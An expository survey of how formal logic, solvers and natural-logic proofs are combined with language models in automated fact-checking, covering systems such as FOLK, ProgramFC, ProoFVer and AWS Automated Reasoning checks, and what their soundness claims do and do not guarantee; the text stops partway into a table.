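# Formal logic as a safeguard for fact-checking with language models: what it can and cannot guarantee

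## Fact-checking pipelines and the logic they borrow

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a claim agrees with the available evidence. The claim may come from a speech or a social-media post, and increasingly it comes from a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Language models now do much of the checking too, but they make mistakes, so many researchers and some companies propose combining them with formal logic. In these proposals, a language model translates the claim and the evidence into formulas, and a second program works out whether the claim follows from the evidence.

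### The steps of a pipeline and the errors at each

A fact-checking pipeline finds a claim, gathers evidence, compares the two and gives a verdict. This division of labour goes back to early work in the field and still guides it, according to *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026). CheckThat!, a series of shared tasks for developers of these systems, adds a search for earlier fact-checks of the same claim near the start and a short explanation of the verdict at the end, as *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes.

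*Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model for every step except the search. The model first splits a complex claim into sub-claims. The pipeline then sends the claim to Google Search and keeps the title and snippet of the top-ranked result. The model uses the claim, the sub-claims and the snippet to write a summary of the evidence, then bases a justification and a verdict on that summary.

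The evidence can be wrong before any reasoning starts. A top-ranked snippet may be out of date or about something else. Finding the right sentences is laborious even for people. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators check 185,445 claims against Wikipedia. When experts searched again for a sample of the claims, with no time limit, the regular annotators had found about 72% of the evidence that the experts found. Much of the shortfall was harmless; one expert listed 34 sentences, mostly film credits, to show that Akshay Kumar is an actor. Their automatic baseline gave the right verdict for 50.91% of claims, but for only 31.87% when it also had to return the right evidence. That system is long out of date, but the gap is still instructive because more than a third of its correct verdicts did not rest on the evidence that the annotators had marked.

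Language models can invent facts in anything they write, a problem usually called hallucination. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) distinguishes hallucinations that contradict the source from those that go beyond it. Suppose a museum's website lists Monday as its closing day. A summary that describes the museum as open on Mondays contradicts the source, while one that adds free entry on Sundays goes beyond it, even if the addition is true. The paper also distinguishes faithfulness, or agreement with a given source, from factuality, or agreement with the world. A summary can therefore be faithful to a website and still be wrong because the website is wrong.

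Faulty inference is the error that occurs in the comparison step, when the model has the right facts but draws a conclusion that doesn't follow from them or misses one that does. About 17% of the claims in FEVER need more than one sentence of evidence. To confirm that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States, for example, a checker has to combine a sentence placing the riots in Los Angeles County with another about that county's population, and a model can retrieve both without connecting them.

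Inconsistent verdicts show up only when someone compares several answers. In *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024) give examples of small models of that time accepting both a fact and its negation, or accepting "A and B" but not A. Lin and colleagues found something similar in sixteen models from 2024 and 2025. On 85 of 400 claims, all sixteen gave the correct verdict. When OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the sixteen, rewrote those claims to mean the opposite, average accuracy fell from 100% to 68%. Some of this drop comes from lucky guesses on the original claims, and some may come from faulty rewrites, but these seem unlikely to explain all 32 percentage points.

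The explanation at the end can compound an earlier error, because it can be fluent whatever the verdict. The system in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* gives the model a professional fact-checker's verdict and has it write an article supporting that verdict. This is sensible when the verdict is right, but when a faulty earlier step has produced the verdict, the same method yields a well-written article defending a mistake.

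### Why logic

Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) criticize the logical approach in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, but they also explain its motive. Language models remain prone to hallucination, bias and inconsistency, and a formal check is meant to constrain them. The systems they discuss are neurosymbolic, meaning that they combine a neural network, here a language model that handles the wording, with a rule-based program that handles the inference. The working assumption is that a claim counts as supported if it follows validly from premises known to be true. Chan and colleagues object that a claim can pass this test and still mislead its readers. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, add a commercial reason for the approach. Banks and hospitals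 operate under strict written policies, and the randomness in a language model's output limits its use there.

Formal logic helps with some of the errors above more than others. It addresses faulty inference directly by replacing the model's inference with a mechanical one, which never approves both a claim and its negation from the same consistent set of premises. It does nothing about outdated evidence. It can expose an invented fact in the claim, because the fact will not follow from the premises, but it treats an invented premise like any other.

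### Valid arguments and sound ones

A premise is a statement that the checker takes as given, such as a sentence from a source or a fact in a database. Here are two premises and a conclusion:

> The museum is closed on Mondays.
> 7 December 2026 is a Monday.
> So the museum is closed on 7 December 2026.

The argument is valid because its form, "every A is B; x is A; so x is B", makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. This is the definition of validity in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*. The premises are said to logically entail the conclusion. Validity depends only on form, so the argument would remain valid if another term replaced "Mondays" throughout.

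So validity is cheap. Change the date:

> The museum is closed on Mondays.
> 8 December 2026 is a Monday.
> So the museum is closed on 8 December 2026.

This argument is valid for the same reason. But 8 December 2026 is a Tuesday, so the second premise is false, and a visitor who trusted the conclusion might miss a museum that was open. A sound argument is a valid argument whose premises are all true. The argument about 7 December is sound if the museum closes on Mondays, but the one about 8 December is unsound whatever days the museum closes. Fact-checkers want sound arguments because a valid form preserves the truth of the premises, so the conclusion is always true.

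The opposite failure is harder to spot, because everything in it looks right:

> The museum is closed on Mondays.
> The museum is closed on 7 December 2026.
> So 7 December 2026 is a Monday.

Both premises and the conclusion are true, but the argument is invalid because the same reasoning can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. If the museum also closes for Christmas, replacing the 7th with 25 December 2026 keeps the premises true but makes the conclusion false, because that day is a Friday.

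The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that finding a flaw in an argument is no ground for rejecting its conclusion. A failed proof of a claim therefore doesn't justify a verdict that the claim is false.

### How a solver tests a claim

A solver is a program that decides whether a set of formulas can all be true together. To use one, somebody, nowadays usually a language model, must first translate the sentences into a formal language. This translation is called formalization. First-order logic, the standard formal language of objects, properties, relations, "all" and "some", renders the museum argument like this, with ∀ for "for every" and → for "if … then":

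- ∀d (Monday(d) → Closed(d))
- Monday(7 December)
- claim: Closed(7 December)

To test whether the premises entail the claim, the solver adds the claim's *negation* to them, here "the museum is not closed on 7 December", and looks for a way to make all three formulas true at once. None exists, because 7 December is a Monday and the rule about Mondays implies that the museum is closed that day, which contradicts the negation. The premises therefore entail the claim.

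This indirect test is equivalent to checking validity directly. An argument is valid when its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false, and the added negation is the claim that the conclusion is false. The test therefore searches for a case in which the premises and the negation are all true, and the argument is valid if no such case exists.

According to *Z3 API in Python*, a guide to programming with the widely used solver Z3, such a search returns "sat" (for satisfiable) when a solution exists and "unsat" when none does. A "sat" result means that the claim does not follow from the premises, but they may either rule it out or leave it open. A second search, with the claim itself added to the premises instead of its negation, determines which. Together, the two results give three outcomes, which correspond to the verdicts that Thorne and colleagues used in FEVER.

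| Claim about the museum | Premises + negation of claim | Premises + claim | Outcome in logic | Fact-checker's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is closed on 7 December | unsat | sat | entailed | supported |
| It is not closed on 7 December | sat | unsat | contradicted | refuted |
| It is closed on 8 December | sat | sat | undetermined | not enough information |

The table applies only if the premises can all be true together. If they contradict one another, both searches return "unsat" and no verdict in the last column fits. Z3 can also return "unknown" when it fails to decide. This differs from "undetermined", which is a definite finding that the premises neither prove nor disprove the claim.

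A solver's results match fact-checking verdicts closely but not perfectly. FEVER's annotators chose "not enough information" when nothing in Wikipedia could settle a claim, whereas a solver returns "undetermined" when the few premises it received don't settle it. The labels also vary between systems. Amazon's commercial checker, which An, Bayless and colleagues describe in a later version of *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, labels an entailed claim "Valid", a contradicted one "Invalid" and an undetermined one "Satisfiable". Logicians use "invalid" more broadly, for any argument whose conclusion does not follow from its premises, including the undetermined cases.

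### Logical and textual entailment

In many fact-checking systems that use no solver, "entailment" means textual entailment, a looser relation than logical entailment. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* repeats the standard definition, that a text T entails another text H if "typically, a human reading T would infer that H is most likely ...".

The two relations come apart on a pair of sentences as plain as these:

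> The museum is closed on Mondays.
> The museum is open on Tuesdays.

Most readers of the first sentence would accept the second, because there would otherwise be little reason to mention Mondays. The first sentence therefore textually entails the second, but does not logically entail it. A museum that closed every day of the week would also be closed on Mondays, so a solver would classify the second sentence as undetermined.

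Thorne and colleagues ran into this difference while checking their annotators' work. An ordinary reader would think the sentence "Shakira is a Colombian singer, songwriter, dancer, and record producer" refutes the claim that Shakira is Canadian. But because people can hold two citizenships, Thorne and colleagues asked annotators to choose "not enough information" unless the evidence was more explicit, which is close to the logician's standard. Yet they generally told annotators to judge whether the selected sentences gave "strong reason to believe" the claim, which is close to the ordinary reader's standard. Their dataset, FEVER, is one of the best known in the field and reflects both standards, so a solver's answer that differs from a FEVER label is not necessarily wrong.

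Systems that test for textual entailment usually rely on a trained classifier. The classifier in Oukelmoun and colleagues' detector has 435 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Given a passage and a claim, it estimates the probabilities of entailment, contradiction and neutral. The detector searches a source separately for the passage that most supports the claim and the passage that most contradicts it, then subtracts the contradiction probability from the entailment probability. If both are low, the score is near zero and the detector marks the claim as unsupported. Oukelmoun and colleagues call their method "logical verification", and the three classes resemble the three outcomes of a solver. But the classifier has learned from labelled examples how sentences tend to relate, so it can be confidently wrong about a pair in cases where a solver, given correct formulas,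 could not be wrong.

### Three meanings of "soundness"

The word "sound" needs care, because this literature applies it to three different things.

An *argument* is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. Chan and colleagues use the word this way when they describe claims as "logically sound".

A *solver* is sound if it never reports that a conclusion follows when it does not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a related use in mathematical logic, where a system of rules is sound if everything derivable in it is valid. *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* (2026) also uses the term in this sense. It counts Z3 and the proof checker Lean as sound and contrasts them with a neural network acting as judge, whose soundness is only probabilistic. Soundness in this sense does not require true premises, so a sound solver will certify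 that the museum is closed on 8 December if it is given the premise that the 8th is a Monday, whether or not that premise is true.

Amazon's *soundness score*, as An and colleagues define it, is 1 − r, where r is the number of wrong approvals divided by the number of all decisions, including rejections. When Bayless and colleagues report that their system "exceeds 99% soundness", they mean this score, and it covers the whole chain, including the language models. It can therefore fall below 100% even when the solver never errs, for instance because a language model translates a sentence badly. It can also be high when approvals are unreliable. A checker that approves ten of 1,000 claims, five of them wrongly, has a soundness score of 99.5%, although half of its approvals are wrong. A checker that approved nothing would score 100%. An and colleagues therefore also report precision, the share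 of approved claims that are correct (50% in the first example), and recall, the share of correct claims that the checker approves.

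## Logic as a way of breaking up claims

Several well-known fact-checking systems use a language model to rewrite the claim in logical form but leave the evidence in ordinary prose. They don't run a solver, which would need both as formulas. Instead, a language model judges the claim, using the logical form as an outline of what to check. These systems give a verdict and an explanation but no proof, so the outline is worth having only if the model judges better with it.

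### A silver medal in Beijing

Wang and Shu (2023), in *Explainable Claim Verification via Knowledge-Grounded Reasoning with Large Language Models*, built a system called FOLK on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time. Their main example is the claim that Lubabalo Kondlo won a silver medal at the 2012 SportAccord World Mind Games, whose inauguration took place in Beijing in July 2011. The model first breaks the claim into predicates, which are relations with their blanks filled in. With the names shortened, they are:

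- Won(Kondlo, silver medal)
- Inaugurated(2012 Mind Games, July 2011, Beijing)

FOLK treats the claim as the conjunction of its predicates, p₁ ∧ p₂, where ∧ means "and". The claim counts as supported if every predicate is true and as refuted if any is false. FOLK has no third verdict for a predicate that the evidence neither confirms nor refutes.

The model then turns each predicate into a question: "What did Kondlo win at the games?" and "When and where did the inauguration take place?" FOLK sends the questions to Google and keeps the top result for each. The results confirm the medal but date the inauguration to December 2011. Finally, the model receives the claim, predicates, questions and answers, and evaluates the predicates one at a time. It marks the first true and the second false, concludes that the conjunction is false, and returns "not supported".

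The verdict is right, but the reasoning is less precise than the notation suggests. The first predicate leaves out the games, so it would be true if Kondlo had won silver anywhere. This did no harm because the question named the games and the model could still read the original claim, but a solver would have had only the predicate. FOLK's explanation for human readers also dates the inauguration to December 2012, a year later than the search result does, and no later step checks the explanation against the evidence.

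### Programs and paraphrases

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning*, use a short program where FOLK has a list of predicates. In their system, ProgramFC, an OpenAI model for writing code called Codex sees 20 sample programs and writes a new one for each claim. One sample claim is that James Cameron and the director of the film *Interstellar* are both Canadian by birth. Its program has four steps:

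1. Verify that James Cameron was born in Canada.
2. Find out who directed *Interstellar*.
3. Verify that this person was born in Canada.
4. Return "true" if steps 1 and 3 both came out true.

A second model, Google's FLAN-T5, handles the first three steps. Step 2 should return Christopher Nolan, who was born in London, so step 3 should find its statement false, which makes the whole claim false. Unlike FOLK, ProgramFC carries an answer from one step into the next and computes the final "and" mechanically, but every other inference depends on a model's judgement.

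Annotators examined 300 claims that ProgramFC had got wrong. Every program ran without a syntax error. For claims that drew on two Wikipedia articles, 71% of the programs were correct and the errors came from FLAN-T5's answers. For claims that drew on four, 77% of the programs were faulty, mostly because the steps didn't fit together properly. Pan and colleagues found that Codex also struggled with claims whose wording doesn't show how to break them up, which are common outside test sets. For example, to check that Aristotle couldn't have used a laptop, a program has to ask when Aristotle lived and when the laptop was invented, but the grammar of the claim doesn't point to either question.

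*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Cost-Effective First-Order Logic Reformulation*, by Asghari, Lakshmanan and colleagues, describes a 2025 system called FOLDCoVe. GPT-4-Turbo translates the claim into first-order logic, using the "or", "all" and "some" that FOLK's plain conjunctions lack, and then translates the formula back into English. A cheaper model judges the restated claim in one pass, without the formula. For example, the claim that Elon Musk and the CEO of Facebook both left Harvard without completing their degrees becomes three simpler statements: Musk attended Harvard, Musk left without a degree, and there is a person who attended Harvard, left without a degree and runs Facebook. The cheaper model refutes the claim on the first statement, since Musk never attended Harvard.

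The formula in the middle is missing brackets. It introduces the Facebook CEO with "∃z", meaning "there is a z such that", but without brackets this phrase applies, on the usual reading, only to "z attended Harvard". The z in the later conditions, about leaving early and running Facebook, is undefined. A solver would have rejected the formula or tested the wrong claim. The mistake has no effect in FOLDCoVe because GPT-4-Turbo's English version keeps the claim's intended meaning.

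### What the scores depend on

All three systems have results on HoVER, a dataset of claims based on Wikipedia. A claim is two-hop, three-hop or four-hop depending on how many articles a checker has to combine. The results are macro-F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number for each verdict (F1) and then average those numbers. Random guessing on a balanced two-way test scores about 50.

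| Test | Judging model | System | Two-hop | Three-hop | Four-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Shu, evidence from search | GPT-3.5 | Model alone, no evidence | 57.1 | 45.0 | 55.9 |
| | | ProgramFC | 71.0 | 51.0 | 52.9 |
| | | FOLK | 66.3 | 54.8 | 60.4 |
| Pan and colleagues, correct evidence supplied | FLAN-T5 | Plain prompt | 73.7 | 65.7 | 58.1 |
| | | ProgramFC, one program per claim | 74.1 | 66.1 | 65.7 |
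| Asghari and colleagues, correct evidence supplied | Mixtral | ProgramFC | 65 | 53 | 61 |
| | | FOLK | 64 | 54 | 51 |
| | | FOLDCoVe | 67 | 61 | 64 |
| Asghari and colleagues, correct evidence supplied | Llama-3-70B | ProgramFC | 66 | 61 | 62 |
| | | FOLK | 42 | 43 | 46 |
| | | FOLDCoVe | 74 | 73 | 71 |

These models are long out of date, so the absolute numbers matter little now. The comparisons are still useful, particularly where they disagree.

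Wang and Shu tested FOLK on 100 examples per dataset. This gives a standard error of about five points, so FOLK's lead over ProgramFC on three-hop claims could easily be luck. The bare model is a poor baseline because it had no search engine, while FOLK did. A fairer comparison gave the model FOLK's own questions and answers, along with a chain-of-thought prompt, which has it reason step by step. This baseline scored 57.8, 41.2 and 44.6. That is some evidence that the predicates help with judging claims as well as with finding good questions. But two of the three scores are worse than guessing, which suggests that something was wrong with the baseline. FOLK also scored about four to six points lower when it searched the whole web instead of Wikipedia.

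The rerun by Asghari and colleagues should have been easier for FOLK because GPT-4-Turbo wrote the predicates and the judging model received the correct evidence instead of a search result. FOLK scored between 51 and 64 with Mixtral as the judge. It fell to between 42 and 46 with Llama-3-70B, even though that model did better than Mixtral in FOLDCoVe. Only the judge had changed, so worse predicates can't explain the drop. Scores that far below 50 may mean that the model gave nearly every claim the same verdict, or that the scoring script misread its replies. FOLK's original lead probably owed a good deal to how well its prompts suited GPT-3.5, and that kind of gain can disappear when the model changes.

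FOLDCoVe did best in the rerun, but the published tables lack the comparisons needed to show why. They don't include a run in which Llama-3-70B judged the original claim directly from the evidence, or one in which GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the claim in clearer English without using logic. Either might have scored as well. Llama-3-70B also relied heavily on memorized knowledge, since FOLDCoVe scored 70 on two-hop claims with no evidence and 74 with the correct articles.

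Pan and colleagues did run the plain prompt, and their result is the most informative of the three. With the same FLAN-T5 model and the same evidence, ProgramFC beat the plain prompt by 7.6 points on four-hop claims, which need the longest reasoning, but by only 0.4 points on two-hop claims and 0.5 on three-hop claims. It also helped small models most. On four-hop claims, a FLAN-T5 with 80 million parameters and a program roughly matched one with 11 billion parameters and no program. The program seems to make up for what the model cannot do on its own. If so, stronger models should need it less.

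### Natural logic

*ProoFVer* (Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos, 2021) keeps a mechanical step at the end but replaces formulas with natural logic, which works directly on ordinary sentences. A model pairs each span of the claim, usually a word or short phrase, with a span of the evidence and labels the relation between them. The labels have exact definitions in terms of sets. For example, "novel" is narrower than "book" because the set of novels lies inside the set of books.

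| Label | Evidence compared with claim | Example (claim → evidence) | Effect on a claim supported so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | same meaning | Kafka → Franz Kafka | still supported |
| Forward entailment | narrower | book → novel | still supported |
| Reverse entailment | broader | novel → book | not enough information |
| Negation | exactly one of the two applies | a short story → not a short story | refuted |
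| Alternation | at most one applies, possibly neither | short story → novel | refuted |
| Independence | none of the above | short story → popular | not enough information |

The labels then go through an automaton, a device that moves between states by fixed rules. This one has three states, one for each FEVER verdict. It starts at "supported" and reads the labels from left to right, and its final state is the verdict.

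Suppose the claim is that *The Trial* is a short story by Kafka, and the evidence describes *The Trial* as a novel by Franz Kafka. The proof has three lines:

1. "The Trial" → "The Trial": equivalence, so the state remains "supported".
2. "is a short story" → "is a novel": alternation, so the state changes to "refuted".
3. "by Kafka" → "by Franz Kafka": equivalence, so the state remains "refuted".

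The verdict is "refuted". After a first conflict, a second negation returns the automaton to "supported", since two negations cancel out, but a second alternation takes it to "not enough information". For example, the fact that dogs are not cats and cats are not poodles doesn't establish whether dogs can be poodles. Once the automaton reaches "not enough information", it stays there.

Krishna and colleagues call the list of labels a proof, and it fully determines the verdict. Anyone who disputes the verdict can find the label responsible. The model must copy its spans from the claim and the evidence, so it cannot invent a quotation. But the model also assigns the labels, and the automaton applies them without checking whether they are correct.

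The automaton can reach the wrong verdict even when the labels are reasonable. One claim in the FEVER data is that the television series *Psych* is neither a drama nor a comedy, but the evidence describes it as a comedy drama. ProoFVer paired "neither a drama" with "drama" and "nor comedy" with "comedy", and labelled each pair a negation. The two negations cancelled out, so ProoFVer marked the false claim as supported. In another case, the word "mistakenly" reversed the meaning of a claim, but the label would have been the same without it. Natural logic also cannot handle date ranges such as "from 1934 to 1940", because the automaton cannot do arithmetic.

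Krishna and colleagues trained ProoFVer on about 145,000 FEVER claims, with proofs they generated automatically using dictionaries and databases. It gave the right verdict for 79.5% of the FEVER test claims, then the highest figure on the public leaderboard, but a conventional classifier using the same retrieval method reached 79.2%. Its lead was much larger on Symmetric FEVER, a variant that exposes models which rely on the wording of the claim alone. ProoFVer scored 81.7% there, against 68.5% for the next best system. The labels therefore added very little on ordinary claims, but they seem to have made the model use the evidence.

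*QA-NatVer* (Aly, Strong and Vlachos, 2023) replaced most of the training with yes/no questions. The system chooses a label based on a language model's answers to questions such as whether one span is a paraphrase of the other or whether the two exclude each other. It also tries merging neighbouring spans. For a claim that an author "was incapable of writing", neither "was incapable" nor "of writing" has a useful match on its own, but the merged span clearly conflicts with evidence that the author wrote four books. With 32 annotated training claims, QA-NatVer reached 64.0% on FEVER, or 70.3% with a stronger model. ProoFVer scored 36.2% with the same 32 claims and 78.5% with its full training set.

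Aly and colleagues also had people check the proofs for 20 claims on which the two systems gave the same verdict. The annotators accepted 87.8% of QA-NatVer's labels but only 63.4% of ProoFVer's, although the fully trained ProoFVer gives more correct verdicts overall. ProoFVer mislabelled even identical spans in about 16% of cases. Aly and colleagues suspect that it learned from its automatically generated training proofs which strings of labels lead to the right verdict, but not what the labels mean. A correct verdict from such a system is therefore weak evidence that its proof is correct.

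### Natural logic against a plain prompt

*Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models* (Strong, Aly and Vlachos, 2024) describes a zero-shot version, which needs no training proofs. A general-purpose model, Llama3-8B, splits the claim, finds the matching evidence and answers ten differently worded questions for each possible label. On four English datasets the system averaged 59.9% accuracy, nine points more than QA-NatVer with the same model and no training.

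Strong and colleagues also asked the same Llama3-8B for a verdict directly, a test that is missing for FOLDCoVe. The plain prompt was more accurate than natural logic on claims about climate (58.6% to 51.1%) and public health (78.2% to 70.0%), but less accurate on scientific claims (57.0% to 58.3%) and on HoVER (57.0% to 60.3%). On average it was almost three points ahead. Strong and colleagues suspect that the plain prompt had an unfair advantage, since Llama 3's very large training set may have included some of the test data. That is plausible, but the result is still no evidence that natural logic makes a model more accurate in general. The benefit of natural logic is that people can trace its verdict step by step.

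Even that verdict depends partly on the model's overall impression. When the model matches a span to the evidence, it also writes a comment on whether the evidence supports or refutes the span, and a keyword search of the comment narrows the choice of labels. For example, one claim is that *Oliver Twist* came out before *The Pickwick Papers*, but the evidence gives 1837 for the first and 1836 for the second. The model works out in its comment that the order is wrong, and natural logic, which could not have compared the dates, only records the result. Without these comments, accuracy fell by 6.8 points on average, more than twice the loss from removing any other component. QA-NatVer similarly takes the model's verdict on the whole claim into account when choosing between proofs, and it lost 3.7 points when this feature was removed.

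### When splitting a claim helps

All of these systems check a claim in pieces, except in FOLDCoVe's final step. Many other fact-checkers do the same in plain English, so researchers can test the value of splitting separately from the value of logic.

*CREDENCE* (2026) points out that a model judging a claim as a whole may let strong evidence for two parts outweigh evidence that contradicts the third. Checking each part separately exposes the false one. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports the same error in cases where the splitter left a multi-part statement whole and the checker approved it on evidence for only some of the parts.

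Splitting claims has had mixed results from the start. In 2024, *QuanTemp* reported that splitting claims about numbers raised macro-F1 by 31.6%, although ProgramFC split some of the claims too finely and others not at all. Also in 2024, *MiniCheck* found that splitting barely changed GPT-4's performance and cost two to four times as much. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2025) investigated why some studies had reported improvements and others declines, and identified several factors, including how a system defines the split and how it assigns evidence to each part.

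Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested how the benefit of splitting claims depends on the evidence given with each part. They split 399 complex claims posted on Twitter during breaking news into 1,169 sub-claims, and annotators marked the evidence sentences relevant to each one. A language model then judged the full claims, with each sub-claim accompanied either by its own marked sentences or by the same block of evidence for the whole claim. Splitting significantly improved the model's judgments only when each sub-claim had its own evidence. With the shared block, it did not help and often made them worse. The pattern held on two further datasets. This is a best case for splitting, since people had selected the evidence by hand and, in the main comparison, had also supplied the correct verdict on each sub-claim.

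The finding helps explain some of the older results. ProgramFC searches again at each step, so it can look up Christopher Nolan once it knows that he directed *Interstellar*, whereas a single search on the original claim wouldn't include his name. On four-hop claims, searching step by step improved retrieval of the right paragraphs by 37.1%. Better evidence, rather than better reasoning, may therefore account for part of ProgramFC's advantage in the open-search tests.

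Akhter and colleagues also replaced the human verdicts on sub-claims with a model's. The model's mistakes carried over into the final verdict, but a model that answered "unverified" when unsure did much less harm to that verdict than one that guessed wrongly. FOLK can only label each predicate true or false, and a single wrong "false" makes it reject the whole claim.

Stronger reasoning can make splitting claims redundant. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) gave a model extra computation to try several lines of reasoning about each numerical claim. Also splitting the claim lowered performance. Some of the sub-questions concerned side issues and distracted the model, and the extra attempts already covered the claim's different aspects. This result contrasts with the large gain from splitting numerical claims in QuanTemp a year earlier, but it fits the pattern in ProgramFC, where outlines helped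 weak models most.

The quality of the splits seems to be a smaller problem than it was. In *VetScore* (2026), a system for checking long answers to veterinary questions, a manual review of 120 splits found problems in 11, or 9%. Five of these slightly changed the meaning of the original, and none left out or invented anything. Correcting the faulty splits changed the scores by only 0.006 on average across the sample.

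### The logic between the parts

Even a perfect split can lose the relation between the parts of a claim. *LOREFACT* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence stating that Mars rotates more slowly than Earth because it has less mass. Both facts are true, but a planet's mass does not directly determine how fast it rotates, so the sentence is false. A checker that splits the sentence into these two facts would approve it. FOLK's conjunction would fail in the same way, because "A and B" can be true when "A because B" is false.

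Xie and colleagues collected 50 statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact in which such a link mattered. Three established checkers, all of which split text into separate facts, missed the link in 48%, 60% and 78% of the statements.

Their own system, LoRe-Factcheck, checks the separate facts in the usual way and then looks for four kinds of link: causal, conditional, temporal and concessive (the kind that "although" expresses). Five language models read the top three search results and vote on whether the link holds. The score is the average of the two checks, so the Mars sentence gets 0.5 instead of 1. The system detected 94% of the links in the PolitiFact statements and 80% in a larger set of 1,080 long answers written by GPT-4o.

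Deciding whether a link holds proved harder. When LoRe-Factcheck had identified the type of link correctly, it judged the link correctly 73.7% of the time. But Xie and colleagues had told GPT-4o to plant errors, and 78% of the links in the dataset are false. If the proportion was similar among the links that the system identified, answering "false" every time would have done better. LoRe-Factcheck also gave the answers an average score of 59, against 89 to 93 from the three older checkers. Xie and colleagues present the lower score as more faithful to the facts, and it is closer to the truth for a dataset full of planted errors. But half the score for each linked statement comes from these same verdicts on links. The five models also approved a statement that seasonal temperature differences would disappear completely if the Earth's axis had no tilt. The reasoning goes in the right direction,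 but "completely" makes the statement false.

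## Checking a claim with a solver

FOLK and similar systems use a language model to judge each part of a claim. Other systems use a solver for the inference, a design that goes back to three papers from 2023. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to translate a logic puzzle into formulas, ran a solver on them and translated the result into an English answer. When the solver rejected a formula, for instance because of an undefined variable like the one in FOLDCoVe's formula about the Facebook CEO, the model received the error message and tried again. *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used Z3 for every kind of problem and could abstain if the formulas contradicted one another or allowed more than one answer. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used a model to translate each problem ten times, ran a solver called Prover9 on each translation, and chose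 the most common result among "true", "false" and "uncertain".

Olausson and colleagues also measured what the solver itself contributes. When the model wrote the formulas and then judged the conclusion without a solver, it did no better than when asked for a verdict straight away, so writing formulas didn't improve its reasoning. With the solver, GPT-4 answered 98.3% of a set of artificial puzzles correctly, 26% more than when it reasoned step by step in English. The solver helped there because the puzzles used short sentences that were easy to translate and often needed several steps of inference. On puzzles that experts had written in more natural language, GPT-4 scored 72.5% with the solver and 75.3% with step-by-step reasoning, a difference that could be chance.

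These systems translate the premises again for every question. A company whose chatbot answers thousands of questions about the same refund policy would rather translate the policy once and check the translation carefully. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a checker that works this way. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that a chatbot's answers follow a company's rules. Bayless and colleagues explain that the system turns a policy document into rules before the chatbot goes into service, then tests each answer against those rules.

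### From a policy document to rules

Bayless and colleagues use the admission policy of an imaginary park:

- Regular admission is $50, and the low-season fee is 75% of that.
- Seniors get a 40% discount, but any discount brings a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half of their final admission in credits. A credit is worth $1 at the gate and costs $0.60, and credits come in blocks of five, so a block costs $3. Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25%.
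- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

The software splits the document into passages, and a language model translates each passage into variables and rules. Every variable has a type. "isLowSeason" is either true or false, a fee is a decimal number, and a visitor's age class is one item from a fixed list. Two of the resulting rules, in ordinary notation, are:

- isLowSeason → admissionFee = 0.75 × baseFee
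- 2 × customerCredits ≤ feeAfterDiscount

The second rule limits credits to half the fee by requiring that twice their value not exceed the fee. If the model writes a malformed rule, it gets the error back and repairs the rule, as in Logic-LM.

The software then merges variables whose descriptions are close in meaning, since different passages may use different names for the same thing, and renames variables that share a name by accident. One 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules. None of the rules contains "all" or "some", and each describes a single case, such as the customer who is asking. Bayless and colleagues consider this sufficient because policies written for people rarely need anything more complicated.

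Every variable also has a description in English, which the second stage relies on. AWS's documentation page *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls these descriptions the most important factor in accurate translation. Its example is a variable for months of employment. If the description is only "how long the employee has worked", a model may not translate "I've been here for two years" correctly. A better description includes an instruction to convert years to months.

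The company can then inspect and correct the rules. For staff who don't read formulas, the software translates each rule into English using fixed templates, rather than a language model that could introduce errors. A report links every rule to the sentences in the document that support it. The software also automatically flags unused variables and rules that contradict one another.

Staff can also write test questions with answers and the result they expect. If the solver's result differs, either the rules or the translation of the test is wrong. To find out which, staff can have the solver generate scenarios directly from the rules, without translation. If a scenario looks wrong to someone who knows the policy, the fault is in the rules.

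Some of the problems found in this review are in the document itself. When Bayless and colleagues formalized Ryanair's refund policy, they found that a clause offering a refund for delays of at least five hours didn't make clear whether passengers who flew anyway could claim it. No translation method can settle that, because the answer depends on what the airline meant. The whole revision took several hours of human work.

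### From an answer to a finding

In the second stage, a language model translates the customer's question and the chatbot's answer into pairs, each with a premise P and a conclusion C. The sentence "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" becomes:

- P: totalAdmissionFund ≥ 50
- C: isEntryAllowed

Amazon uses "premise" only for conditions that come from the conversation, although logicians would also call the policy's rules premises. Bayless and colleagues write M for all the policy's rules together. The solver's four possible findings can be defined exactly, using ⊨ for "entails" and ¬ for "not". The table's examples use a small policy with two rules: full-time employees with more than 12 months' service are eligible for parental leave, and length of service is never negative.

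| Finding | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
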